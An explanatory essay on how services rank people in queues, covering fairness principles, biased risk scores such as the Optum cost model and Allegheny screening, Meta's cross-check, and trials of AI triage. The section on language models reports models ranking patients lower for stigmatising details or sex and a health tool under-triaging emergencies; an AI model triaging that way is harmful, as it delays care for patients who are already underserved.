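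John and Millum explain the difference by a duty of fairness. People in a queue accept restrictions that benefit everyone, and someone who cuts in takes the benefit without accepting the restrictions. An express checkout is part of the rules. On this account, an operator may favour quick cases if it sets up the queue that way, but it has strong reason not to do so quietly after telling people that the queue runs in order of arrival. Emergency departments' fast tracks, like express checkouts, are part of the rules.

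Ranking by benefit per minute penalizes a patient at every visit for the extra time he takes because he needs an interpreter or has four illnesses instead of one. The comparison with an express checkout doesn't resolve this complaint, because he can't choose to take less time the way a shopper can choose to buy less.

### Waiting time

John and Millum argue that being first in line does not by itself give someone a moral claim to be served first. They imagine that the American government has a small supply of a flu drug and appoints a commission to decide by the end of the week who should get it. On Monday, frightened people start queueing outside the building. It seems odd to think that by queueing they have obliged the government to serve them in that order.

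Waiting time does have several useful properties, they argue. Staff can start helping the first person without finding and assessing everyone else. People can predict when their turn will come. If candidates have similar claims, serving them in order of arrival also keeps their waits more equal than a lottery, which may pass over the same person repeatedly. These advantages weaken as the claims diverge, and the claims in the table differ a lot.

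Persad and colleagues would leave waiting time out of the ranking. They argue that in practice it favours people who hear about a service early, travel quickly and can queue without losing pay or finding childcare. John and Millum think this problem comes from how waiting time is applied, and that it depends on the queue. An online form removes the need to travel and stand in line, but it still favours people who know the form exists. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, and an operator can check who joins its own queue early.

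Haustein and Jox conclude that their day hospital should give a free place to the most recent referral instead of the oldest, because it would then treat people earlier in their illness. The hospital has 18 places and patients stay eight or nine months, so it can take about 25 a year. Doctors refer two to three times that many. If few people leave the list, it grows by 25 to 50 names a year. Waits ran from a few weeks to over a year. The teenagers stayed out of school while they waited, which made them harder to treat, and anyone who turned 18 dropped off the list. Some families also seemed to stop looking for alternatives because they felt they had a place.

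They considered ranking by need or benefit but rejected it because they know of no valid way to measure either among patients who are all severely ill, and because regularly reassessing the whole list would use up staff time. Software that could reassess patients using little staff time would weaken the second reason but not the first. Filleul and Racine's reply, *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources* (2025), called "last come, first served" original and provocative, but objected that it shares the difficulties of other approaches in which experts deduce the right rule from principles.

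### Chance

A lottery treats people equally in a way that no ranking does, needs almost no information, and is hard to corrupt. Persad and colleagues add that it stops small differences between candidates from having drastic effects. They would use it only as part of a larger system, because on its own it also ignores large differences, such as the one between someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months.

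The philosopher John Broome's theory explains why a lottery can be fair. People have claims on a good, and fairness requires satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, the nearest substitute is to give each an equal chance. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) argues that if you can save either five people or one, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. On this view, an operator may be right to put a patient at the bottom of a list even though doing so is unfair to him, a distinction people often miss.

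Unequal claims would call for a weighted lottery. According to Elster's *Taming Chance* (1987), West Germany once admitted medical students this way, with chances proportional to their points. In our example, if claims are proportional to need, A has a 57% chance of going first, B 29%, C 10% and D 5%. If they are proportional to benefit, A's chance falls to 15% and B's rises to 59%. Critics object that nobody could calculate such weights properly, but the larger difficulty may be that somebody still has to choose between need and benefit before the draw.

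Lotteries are rare, and Elster thinks this is partly because people dislike admitting that they have run out of reasons: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." A risk score can be one of those rituals. If a model gives two patients risks of 30.2% and 30.1%, and its typical error is several percentage points, putting the first patient ahead is close to a coin toss, even though the scores make it look like a finding.

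### Disadvantage

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. People disagree about whether "worse off" means lacking something now, as the sickest person lacks health, or having had less over a whole life. Persad and colleagues take the second view. Their preferred system gives priority to younger people who haven't yet had a complete life, and also uses prognosis, the number of lives saved and, in some circumstances, a lottery.

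Others would count poverty or discrimination. The best argument for this is that they often cause the poor health that lowers a person's expected benefit, so a rule that ranks by benefit would penalise someone for the effects of an earlier injustice. Applying one standard to everybody doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Elster, in *Local Justice*, his book on how institutions share out scarce goods and burdens, notes that adoption agencies often screen out older, single or low-income parents, whichever child is being placed. Disabled and minority infants, who are already the hardest to place, then have an even smaller chance of adoption.

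Most institutions don't try to compensate people for bad luck in other parts of their lives. Elster observes that a transplant team may take account of a patient's unusual genes but would never move him up because he had lost his job. This can be defended, since a hospital knows little about a patient's life as a whole, finding out would be intrusive, and other parts of the state exist to deal with poverty. And if, by Larrey's principle, a colonel's rank mustn't help him, it is not obvious that a private's should.

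An operator that wants to give extra weight to disadvantaged people has to decide how much, because different weights can produce different orders. Suppose C comes from a disadvantaged group, and the service ranks by benefit but multiplies the benefit to people in that group. Doubling C's 8 points gives 16, which leaves C behind B's 20. Tripling them gives 24 and puts C first.

### Weights, cut-offs, scales and tie-breaks

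Each principle misses something, so most real systems combine several, and much of the disagreement is then about details that look technical. One common method is to add up points, as the American army did in 1945 to decide which soldiers could go home first. Soldiers got points for combat medals, which reward past conduct, and for children, which indicate need.

Suppose a clinic gives each patient one point for each percentage point of risk if they go without attention, and one for each hour waited. A scores 61, D 35, B 32 and C 16. If the clinic gives two points an hour instead, D scores 65 and overtakes A, who has 62. Both versions would fit a public statement that the clinic considers "clinical risk and time waited". If the clinic combines need and benefit into one score, B ranks above A only when need has less than a third of the weight. The weights in American organ allocation have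 varied by organ. When Persad and colleagues wrote, the points for kidneys depended mainly on waiting time, and those for hearts mainly on how sick the patient was.

The cut-offs between priority categories also affect the order. If "urgent" means a risk of at least 25%, and the longest wait goes first within each category, the order is B, A, D, C. Raising the cut-off to 50% changes the order to A, D, C, B, so B moves from first to last with the same risk and wait.

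Scoring scales hide choices in the same way. The National Disability Authority reproduces a scoring sheet for occupational therapy that gives 2 points for living alone, 1 for living with a spouse, and 2 for having no adaptations at home, such as a raised toilet seat. It also gives 2 points for being likely to deteriorate within a few weeks without therapy, for instance by developing pressure sores. Someone who lives alone in an unadapted home therefore scores 4, while an otherwise similar person with a spouse, an adapted home and a high risk of pressure sores scores 3. Whoever wrote the sheet chose that order, perhaps rightly, because people living alone have nobody to notice when things go wrong. The severity numbers in Meta's integrity value involve the same sort of choice.

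A rule meant only for breaking ties can end up deciding most cases. Elster gives the example of firms that lay off the least skilled workers first and use length of service only to separate people of equal skill. Their measure of skill is often so crude that nearly everyone ties, so length of service decides most of the layoffs. Australia's home-care programme similarly ranks people by four categories and then by date of approval, so the date can matter a great deal to people in a large category. Moving from bands to a precise score has the opposite effect. Exact ties become very rare, and a service that used to rank people by waiting time within each band stops doing so unless someone adds waiting time to the score.

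### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta usually removes posts that its systems flag as breaking the rules, and some of these removals are mistakes. Since 2013 it has sent certain flagged posts to a separate queue for extra human review before acting, under a programme now called cross-check. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains how it chooses them. In one part of the programme, a "cross-check ranker" orders posts by how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be wrong, how many people the post would reach, and how sensitive the account is. The last factor comes largely from lists that staff have compiled.

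In the other part, being on a list is enough to get extra review. Until September 2020 most employees could add a name, and in October 2021 about 660,000 users and entities were listed. The lists included politicians, prominent publishers, and human rights defenders at risk of harassment through mass reporting. They also included high-value advertisers, in Meta's words "to protect revenue and build long-term trust in our platform."

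A good argument for ranking by account is that if Meta wrongly removes a report from a journalist in a war zone, many people lose something important, and the journalist may be a target for false complaints. This argument doesn't apply to an advertiser's spending. But the ranking counts both vulnerability and spending as "sensitivity", so you can't tell from the score which one gave an account priority. A mistake against a user with few followers counts for little, however much it matters to that user. Delay also has a different effect in this queue, because a flagged post that breaks the rules stays up while it waits.

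In October 2021, after disclosures in the Wall Street Journal, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, took up cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for some users. Meta asked the Board, among other things, which criteria should decide who gets that review. Meta had told the Board that cross-check served the company's human rights commitments, but the Board's December 2022 opinion found that the programme seemed designed more directly around "business concerns", as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reported.

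Meta responded in an update to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it had built the system to prevent mistaken removals and that its changes would make the system "more effective, accountable and equitable". It promised to consult civil society groups about the criteria, explore letting them nominate accounts, and set time limits for reviews. The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had also committed to greater protection for journalists and human rights defenders. These changes mostly concern who gets onto the lists. Meta's page, updated in November 2024, still lists high-value advertisers as eligible, although much of the text describes the programme as it was in 2021.

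### Who sets the weights

In cross-check, a company chose the weights for its own queue, partly to protect revenue. Public services have conflicts of interest too. Elster describes institutions as caught between applicants' needs, outside agencies' demands and their own organisational requirements. A ministry usually sets the total supply and sometimes the criteria, and local staff decide the rest.

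Leaving the decision to experts has a mixed record. In the 1940s an American committee allocated penicillin without consulting the public. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle chose who would get dialysis partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. Critics said the region was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure, referring to the writer who lived alone in the woods. The committee members probably didn't think they were imposing their own way of life on anyone.

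Surveys of staff at least reveal such habits. The National Disability Authority summarises an international study of speech and language therapists, who most often set priorities by severity, available resources, diagnosis and age. They were most likely to give high priority to infants, toddlers with feeding difficulties and children who stutter. A study of 55 occupational therapy services in Quebec found that staff commonly gave low priority to problems with independence or quality of life that posed no danger, including difficulty getting out of the house. That is a reasonable clinical position, but someone stuck at home might disagree. Because these studies record what staff do, they can't show what patients would choose. The Authority also found that staff still disagree about what is urgent even when they follow structured criteria, and it recommends consulting the public and likely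 users about what priority should mean.

There is less evidence about what the public wants. Haustein and Jox cite two surveys, from 2016 and 2022, in which lay people, and to some extent health professionals, tended to regard waiting lists as fair. Persad and colleagues point to a public preference for giving scarce life-saving treatment to younger people. Neither result shows how many extra hours of waiting should offset ten points of risk, which the designer of a score needs to know.

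Researchers can use a discrete-choice experiment to estimate how much weight people give each feature of a case. They show people pairs of cases, ask which should go first, and calculate the weights from many answers. Suppose case A leads on need by twice as many points as case B leads on benefit. Someone who finds it equally hard to choose between them is giving need a third of the weight and benefit two-thirds. But if half the respondents firmly choose A and half firmly choose B, the average looks the same as if everyone were undecided, and a weight of one third would represent almost nobody.

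Voting doesn't remove self-interest. Elster points out that if union members expect layoffs never to reach half the workforce, the most senior 51% can vote for a rule that protects workers by length of service, confident that they will keep their jobs. Self-interest could similarly skew a survey of people who are currently well or already near the front of the queue.

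## When does a score rank people by something other than need?

Even a service that has settled its weights and wants to rank people strictly by need has to train its model on past records, and hospital and council records don't measure need directly. The model therefore predicts a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as next year's medical bills. If a person's need barely shows in the proxy, the model puts them at the back of the queue, however accurately it predicts the proxy.

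Suppose a programme gives extra nursing to people with complicated illnesses. Its managers care about who will become seriously ill, but its records hold what doctors diagnosed and what insurers paid. The model predicts payments, and the programme enrols the people with the highest predictions, so it ranks people by expected spending. An undiagnosed illness never enters the records, and a diagnosed illness may lead to few bills. The usual accuracy test can't detect either problem because it compares predictions with payments, not with illness.

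### A score that predicted spending

Large American health systems run programmes of this kind, called high-risk care management. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in *Science* of the commercial score that one hospital used to select patients for its programme. They had the records of 49,618 primary-care patients, 6,079 Black and 43,539 white, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. A score at or above the 97th percentile qualified a patient automatically. Between the 55th and 96th percentiles, the software only flagged the patient, and enrolment depended partly on the doctor, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

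If the score tracked need, Black and white patients with equal scores would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. In a simulation, a Black patient just below the cut-off for automatic enrolment swapped places with a white patient just above it whenever the Black patient was sicker. The Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

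The score predicted costs well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) attributes this to discrimination and barriers to care, and says that poorer, rural and less-educated patients lose out in the same way. The score didn't use race, so deleting race from the data would not have changed the scores.

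Changing the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict, helped. The researchers trained models on the same records to predict total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 27% when it was chronic conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 reanalysis of the data they released, also found a racial difference in the high-risk group under the cost labels but not under chronic conditions.

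The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. They measured bias as how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. The new label reduced this bias by 84% according to the published study, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. Chronic conditions are also a proxy, since someone who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. If Black patients also go undiagnosed more often, the study understated the original gap.

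### What happened to the score

The study didn't name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Government Technology reported that on 25 October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive, asking him to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or else stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", and that the model was only one of several things meant to guide enrolment, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

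The first half of that reply is true but only describes the problem. The second half is somewhat convincing for patients in the middle band, where doctors had a say, and less so for those above the 97th percentile. An industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that the study had looked at only one medical centre and that the way the centre used the tool might be to blame. The manufacturer's own check on national data makes that unlikely to be the full explanation.

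Other companies sold similar scores. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers declined to comment on the findings. In February 2024 Obermeyer told the senators that many of the algorithms were still in use. He proposed barring developers from advertising a model that predicts costs as one that predicts "health needs". A buyer could enforce this rule without seeing the code.

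Some hospitals have chosen different labels. UC Davis Health in California, for example, predicts unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the health system's staff compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and neighbourhood. Visits probably reflect illness more closely than bills do, but people also go to emergency departments because they have no family doctor, and some very sick people stay away.

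Adding more data can make a model worse when its label is a poor one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care-management case to ask which facts about patients a model should include. Living close to a hospital, for example, may raise a person's bills but have little to do with illness, or even go with slightly better health. Including it makes the model better at predicting costs but worse at finding sick patients. The paper recommends leaving out a fact if, given everything else in the model, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy and a lower value of the real outcome, or the reverse. Applying this rule requires some measure of the real outcome, which the service lacked to begin with.

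Many models can predict the same label about equally accurately and still pick different patients, so no label has a single best list. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) used the same released data to test whether searching among such models leads to fairer choices. The search missed many lists that were equally useful and less discriminatory.

### Records of earlier decisions

Most services, like Meta with its review queue, learn outcomes only for the cases they attend to. Suppose a child-protection hotline receives 1,000 reports from each of two districts, and 100 of the reports in each involve real harm. Staff investigate 60% of the reports from the first district and 30% from the second, choosing at random within each, and always detect harm when it is present. The records will then show about 60 cases of harm in the first district and 30 in the second. A model that counts uninvestigated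 reports as harmless will rate families in the first district as about twice as risky. If staff use those ratings to decide whom to investigate, they will investigate even more families there and find more harm, so the next year's records will appear to confirm the ratings.

Training the model only on investigated reports fixes this example because staff chose those reports at random, so the rate of harm among them is 10% in both districts. If staff in the second district had picked the 300 most alarming reports, and these contained 80 of the 100 harmed children, the rate among its investigated reports would be 27% and the model would be biased toward that district instead. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies it in a framework that also covers bail and lending, where a bank never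 learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Sometimes the outcome is recorded for everyone, but attention has changed it. In the 1990s, American researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A queue based on this prediction would have put them near the back.

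A model that learns from the levels nurses assigned will copy the nurses' mistakes. Basu cites a 2023 audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments, which compared each patient's level on the Emergency Severity Index with the care the visit required. Nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, usually one that was too urgent. They under-triaged 3.3% of patients, and did so about 19% more often for Black patients than for white patients and 37% more often for patients who had recently been in intensive care. The trained model in the three American emergency departments avoids part of this problem by predicting intensive care, surgery and admission instead of the nurse's level. But doctors decide on those too, and their decisions may depend on whether beds are free.

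### Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline score predicts whether a child will be removed from home. The county seeks removals and a judge approves them, so the score reflects what the agency tends to do as well as the danger to the child. Its inputs come from public records, such as jail bookings, juvenile probation and publicly funded mental-health treatment. Therapy that a parent pays for privately does not appear in these records. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks called this poverty profiling in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*.

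In 2023 researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published a critique of the values in the tool's design. They pointed out, for example, that the tool gives a household the highest score of any child in it, so a large family has more chances of a high score than a small one. If four siblings score 6, 9, 11 and 18, the family counts as an 18. The researchers also objected to inputs that families can't change, such as a parent's old record with the juvenile justice system. A high enough score leads to an investigation unless a supervisor steps in, so these choices matter most near the cut-off.

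The developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, answered part of this by comparing the scores with records from a Pittsburgh children's hospital, which the county doesn't control. Children with the highest scores had more visits for injuries, so the score picks up some real danger. It could still exaggerate the danger for poor families, because a score can be related to injuries overall and be too high for one group.

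Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2022 that if Allegheny County had followed the score alone, it would have investigated about two-thirds of reported Black children and about half of other reported children. The hotline's staff disagreed with the score in about a third of cases and narrowed the gap. County officials told the Associated Press that the calculation was hypothetical because staff can always overrule the score. That is a fair point about what happened to families, but it supports the staff's judgment more than the score. Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022. Allegheny kept its own, and by January 2023 the US Justice Department was examining complaints that the tool might discriminate against disabled parents.

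### Scoring homeless people for housing

The VI-SPDAT, the American homelessness questionnaire, scored people on what they were willing to tell an interviewer, often a stranger, about drug use, violence or exchanging sex for money. Someone who didn't trust the interviewer scored lower and looked less vulnerable. A single adult could score up to 17 points, and 8 or more usually indicated long-term supported housing. A 2019 analysis of data from Oregon, Virginia and Washington found that white people tended to score higher than people of colour, and a 2018 study found that the same person could get quite different scores on different occasions.

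Around the start of 2021, OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the questionnaire, announced plans to phase it out. Los Angeles kept using a version of it. In 2023 the news site The Markup reported that Black and Latino people there received lower priority scores than white people. The city's homelessness authority acknowledged problems and said it was already working with university researchers on an overhaul.

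Allegheny's housing model uses county records, so people don't have to disclose anything to get a high score. But it has little information about people who recently moved to the county or have avoided its hospitals and jails, so the county uses a separate questionnaire for those with too little data. Predicting jail bookings also gives priority to people whose troubles bring them to the attention of the police, which may never happen to a frail man who sleeps quietly in his car.

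A service that abandons its score has to rank people another way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites research on American housing vouchers, where officials rank applicants by hand-written categories. Those categories mixed local ties and health needs with ideas about which poor people deserve help, and nobody had linked them to any particular housing outcome.

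### High risk and large benefit

Even a perfect prediction of each person's risk would not show how much attention would help them. Researchers can use data from a randomised experiment to estimate how much the help changed the outcome for different kinds of people, then compare a list ordered by risk with a list ordered by estimated effect.

Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess studied which students to remind to renew their financial aid, using data on more than 53,000 American college students, some of whom received reminders. In one year, 37% of students filed early without a reminder, and reminders raised the figure by 6.4 percentage points on average. Students with a middling chance of filing gained most, so reminding those least likely to file was a poor choice. The least likely probably had problems that a text message couldn't solve, while the most likely were going to file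 anyway. Reminding half of the students, chosen by the researchers' preferred method, achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone.

Kosuke Inoue, Athey and Yusuke Tsugawa found something similar in medicine, using two trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment with 10,672 patients in all. Choosing patients by estimated benefit led to an average gain of about 9 percentage points in the outcome the trials measured, compared with less than 2 when they chose everyone whose blood pressure was above the usual cut-off. Researchers studying a charity's cash grants in Kenya found that the poorest households often didn't gain the most. They concluded that choosing purely by poverty was hard to justify unless a planner cared very strongly about the worst off. Some planners do, and the dispute over need and benefit as principles suggests that experiments can't settle whether they are right.

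To rank people by effect, a service must have run an experiment or have data good enough to stand in for one. Even then, estimates for small groups are noisy. Athey and her co-authors found that combining a prediction of what would happen without help with the experimental results was more reliable than using estimated effects alone. Ranking by effect can also mislead if the service measures the wrong outcome. A hospital that ranked patients by estimated cost savings would repeat the mistake that Obermeyer's team found.

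Staff may not follow the ranking. Liu and colleagues describe an early trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the job programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers mostly ignored it. They also mention Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school. Prediction alone doesn't give pupils the help they need, and an observational study found that the system had weak or no effects on their success.

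### Language models and details in the notes

A conventional model uses a fixed list of facts, but a language model reads the whole note, so any phrase in it can move a patient up or down the queue. Philip Jarrett and colleagues tested this on emergency department records from two American hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Stanford's in California. They matched up patients who had looked similarly ill on arrival and asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse and should go first (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). Given only neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance.

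The researchers then added one detail at a time to the summary of the patient who had deteriorated. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department shifted the models' choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this shift was harmful in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies shifted it in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

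Stigmatising wording also did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the paired phrases don't always state the same facts. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes one who injected drugs that day. Part of the shift may therefore reflect different medical information. That would hardly justify making the patient wait, since injecting heroin raises the risk of serious infection.

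The design shows how much weight the models give a detail, but it is weaker evidence of whether the detail is useful in real records, because the researchers inserted it and it carried no information about the patient. Frequent visitors might be at lower risk on average in some hospitals. A model that took visits into account would then be right more often than not, but still wrong about the frequent visitor who is having a heart attack. The models also compared two patients at a time, in a study rather than a working department. Jarrett concludes that bias varies by model, so hospitals should check each one against what happened to their past patients.

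Sex can have a larger effect than any of these details. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three commercial models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and changed only the patient's age and sex. Each model answered 30 times for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for young men in 29 of 30 answers and for young women in 2. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 20 answers for men and 2 for women, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 7 for men and none for women. The difference disappeared at age 65.

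The models' diagnoses partly explain this. For young women, they tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they still listed a tumour as a possibility. They rated the severity about the same for both sexes, at 7 to 9 out of 10, but sent the women to an ordinary appointment. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension may be the more likely diagnosis for the women, but as with the X-ray that was probably normal, the dangerous alternative should count for more. Wong's test covers a single set of symptoms, so it can't show how often this happens.

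Social labels can also raise a person's priority. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues attached labels such as "homeless" or "high income" to otherwise identical emergency cases. The project grew to more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models, according to *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*. The models recommended urgent care more often for some cases labelled Black or homeless, and recommended far more mental-health assessments than doctors thought appropriate for some cases labelled gay or transgender. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested positive and negative versions of 32 patient descriptions and also found discriminatory effects.

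Older models still aren't the safer choice in every respect. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models did better than conventional machine learning with missing data and with patients unlike those in the training set, but the language models' answers also varied by sex, especially within some racial groups.

A language model may also rank an emergency too low because it gives too little weight to missing an emergency compared with sending someone for care unnecessarily, rather than because it misjudges the danger. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which used 60 cases written by clinicians, OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice usually became less urgent when a friend or relative in the case played the symptoms down.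 *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two explanations. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, then ask it separately for a recommendation. From the two answers, they work out how much weight its recommendations give to a missed emergency compared with an unnecessary trip.

If missing an emergency is k times as bad as sending someone unnecessarily, the model should send everyone whose probability of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (k + 1). A 50% threshold implies that the two errors are equally bad, and a 10% threshold implies that a missed emergency is nine times as bad. A hospital could correct a poor ratio by stating the one it wants, but that would not help the frequent visitor if the label has already lowered the model's estimate of how ill he is.

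## Does AI ordering get people helped sooner, and does it improve outcomes?

A good score helps a patient only if it gets staff to her sooner and the earlier attention changes what happens next. Woznitza and colleagues measured both in LungIMPACT, a trial of X-ray prioritisation at five NHS trusts. Prioritisation brought reports forward by about half a day, but people with lung cancer were not diagnosed any sooner.

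### Chest X-rays at five NHS trusts

The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers randomly switched prioritisation on or off for each weekday at each site. On "off" days the software didn't flag suspicious X-rays on the worklist, but whoever wrote the report still saw its markings on the image. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the order from any effect the software has on accuracy.

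| Median time from the X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| an urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| a CT scan that the report called for | 6 days | 7 days |
| any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was larger than chance could easily explain. The wait for "any later CT scan", the detailed scan that normally follows a suspicious X-ray, is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because it covers all 13,347 patients who had a CT for any reason, most of whom didn't have cancer. Cancer stage was also similar in both groups.

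Thirteen hours is about 1% of the six weeks between X-ray and diagnosis, so faster reports could not have achieved much unless they also shortened the wait for the next test. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of ten days. With 558 cancers, the results are compatible with anything from a diagnosis about eight days sooner to about seven days later. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could not have detected a gain of half a day.

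Woznitza and colleagues think the reports didn't arrive early enough to change what followed, probably because the hospitals lacked the capacity to report at once and to arrange the next tests. Under the national pathway, patients should have a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days. With a wait that long, an earlier report mostly lets the patient join the queue half a day earlier. Over the whole trial, 88 patients had a same-day CT with prioritisation on and 84 with it off.

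The trial's design may exaggerate the one gain it found. Reports took about two days, and the same staff presumably handled X-rays from both "on" and "off" days, so they could report a flagged X-ray from Tuesday before one from an "off" Monday. Part of the 13-hour gap may therefore be extra delay in the comparison group.

Prioritisation may still have brought a few people to a CT sooner. Among the CT scans done within 14 days, 1,452 followed X-rays from "on" days and 1,314 followed X-rays from "off" days, although the "on" days had slightly fewer X-rays. The time from X-ray to CT for these scans was 8 days in both groups, but that comparison can't show whether more patients were scanned within the 14 days. Cancer diagnoses did not come measurably sooner.

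The software flagged something on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people with lung cancer, so poor detection doesn't explain the result. Diagnosis took a median of 38 days when the software and the reporter both found an abnormality, but 106 days for the 53 people whose X-ray the software flagged and the reporter called normal. Some of those flags may have concerned something other than the tumour, and the researchers know of only a few cases in which the reporter clearly made a mistake. But getting a "normal" report 13 hours sooner wouldn't speed up these people's diagnosis, so if these delays are avoidable, the remedy is a second look at the image.

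The researchers recommend that hospitals installing X-ray software for patients like these leave out worklist prioritisation, because it adds cost and complexity. They tested only one product, qXR, but argue that a more accurate one would do little better because qXR already flagged most of the cancers. A trial of the same company's software is under way in Glasgow.

### Reports while the patient was still in the building

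The team had reason to expect more because of an earlier trial without AI at Homerton University Hospital in London, described in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022). In randomly chosen half-day sessions, a radiographer trained to interpret X-rays reported each image before the patient left the department. In the other sessions, the radiographer reported within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it.

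The standard reports took a median of only one hour, so faster reporting can hardly account for the 31 days. The more likely cause is that, in the immediate sessions, the hospital offered a same-day CT to everyone whose X-ray looked suspicious, and the radiographer could request the scan directly. Of the 49 people who turned out to have lung cancer, 15 had a CT that day, without having to go home, wait for a letter and come back.

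The size of the gain is uncertain because it rests on 49 cancers at one hospital, and small trials that find a large effect often overstate it. The team also replaced its planned main measure, time to treatment, with time to diagnosis, which it considered easier to date. A neighbouring hospital with ordinary reporting also had a median of 63 days, which supports the comparison, although only 11 patients there had lung cancer.

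Two British services also became faster after installing X-ray software and reorganising their work at the same time, according to the LungIMPACT paper. At one trust the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6. At a Scottish site the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the site had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the tests. Because the changes were made together, these before-and-after comparisons can't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the software.

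Sometimes an alert reaches people who can act on it immediately. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial at four comprehensive stroke centres, hospitals equipped to remove a clot from the brain at any hour. Software checked each scan for a blocked large artery and alerted the team by group message.

The centres switched the system on at different, randomly chosen times, so each could serve as a comparison for the others. Among 243 patients who had clots removed, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the system. It included both software and messaging, and either could have saved the time. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

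### An emergency triage tool, before and after

The main study of AI triage in working emergency departments, published by Andrew Taylor and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, has no control group. It compares 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and after each of the three American departments adopted software that recommends a level from 1 to 5 and leaves the decision to the nurse. The software's maker funded the work.

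Nurses put 78.8% of the patients who later needed critical care in levels 1 and 2 before adoption, and 83.1% afterwards. The share of all patients in those two levels fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, based on the counts in Levin and colleagues, so the increase did not come from sending more people to the top. The levels therefore separated critically ill patients from the rest better than before, although about 17% of critically ill patients still started in lower levels.

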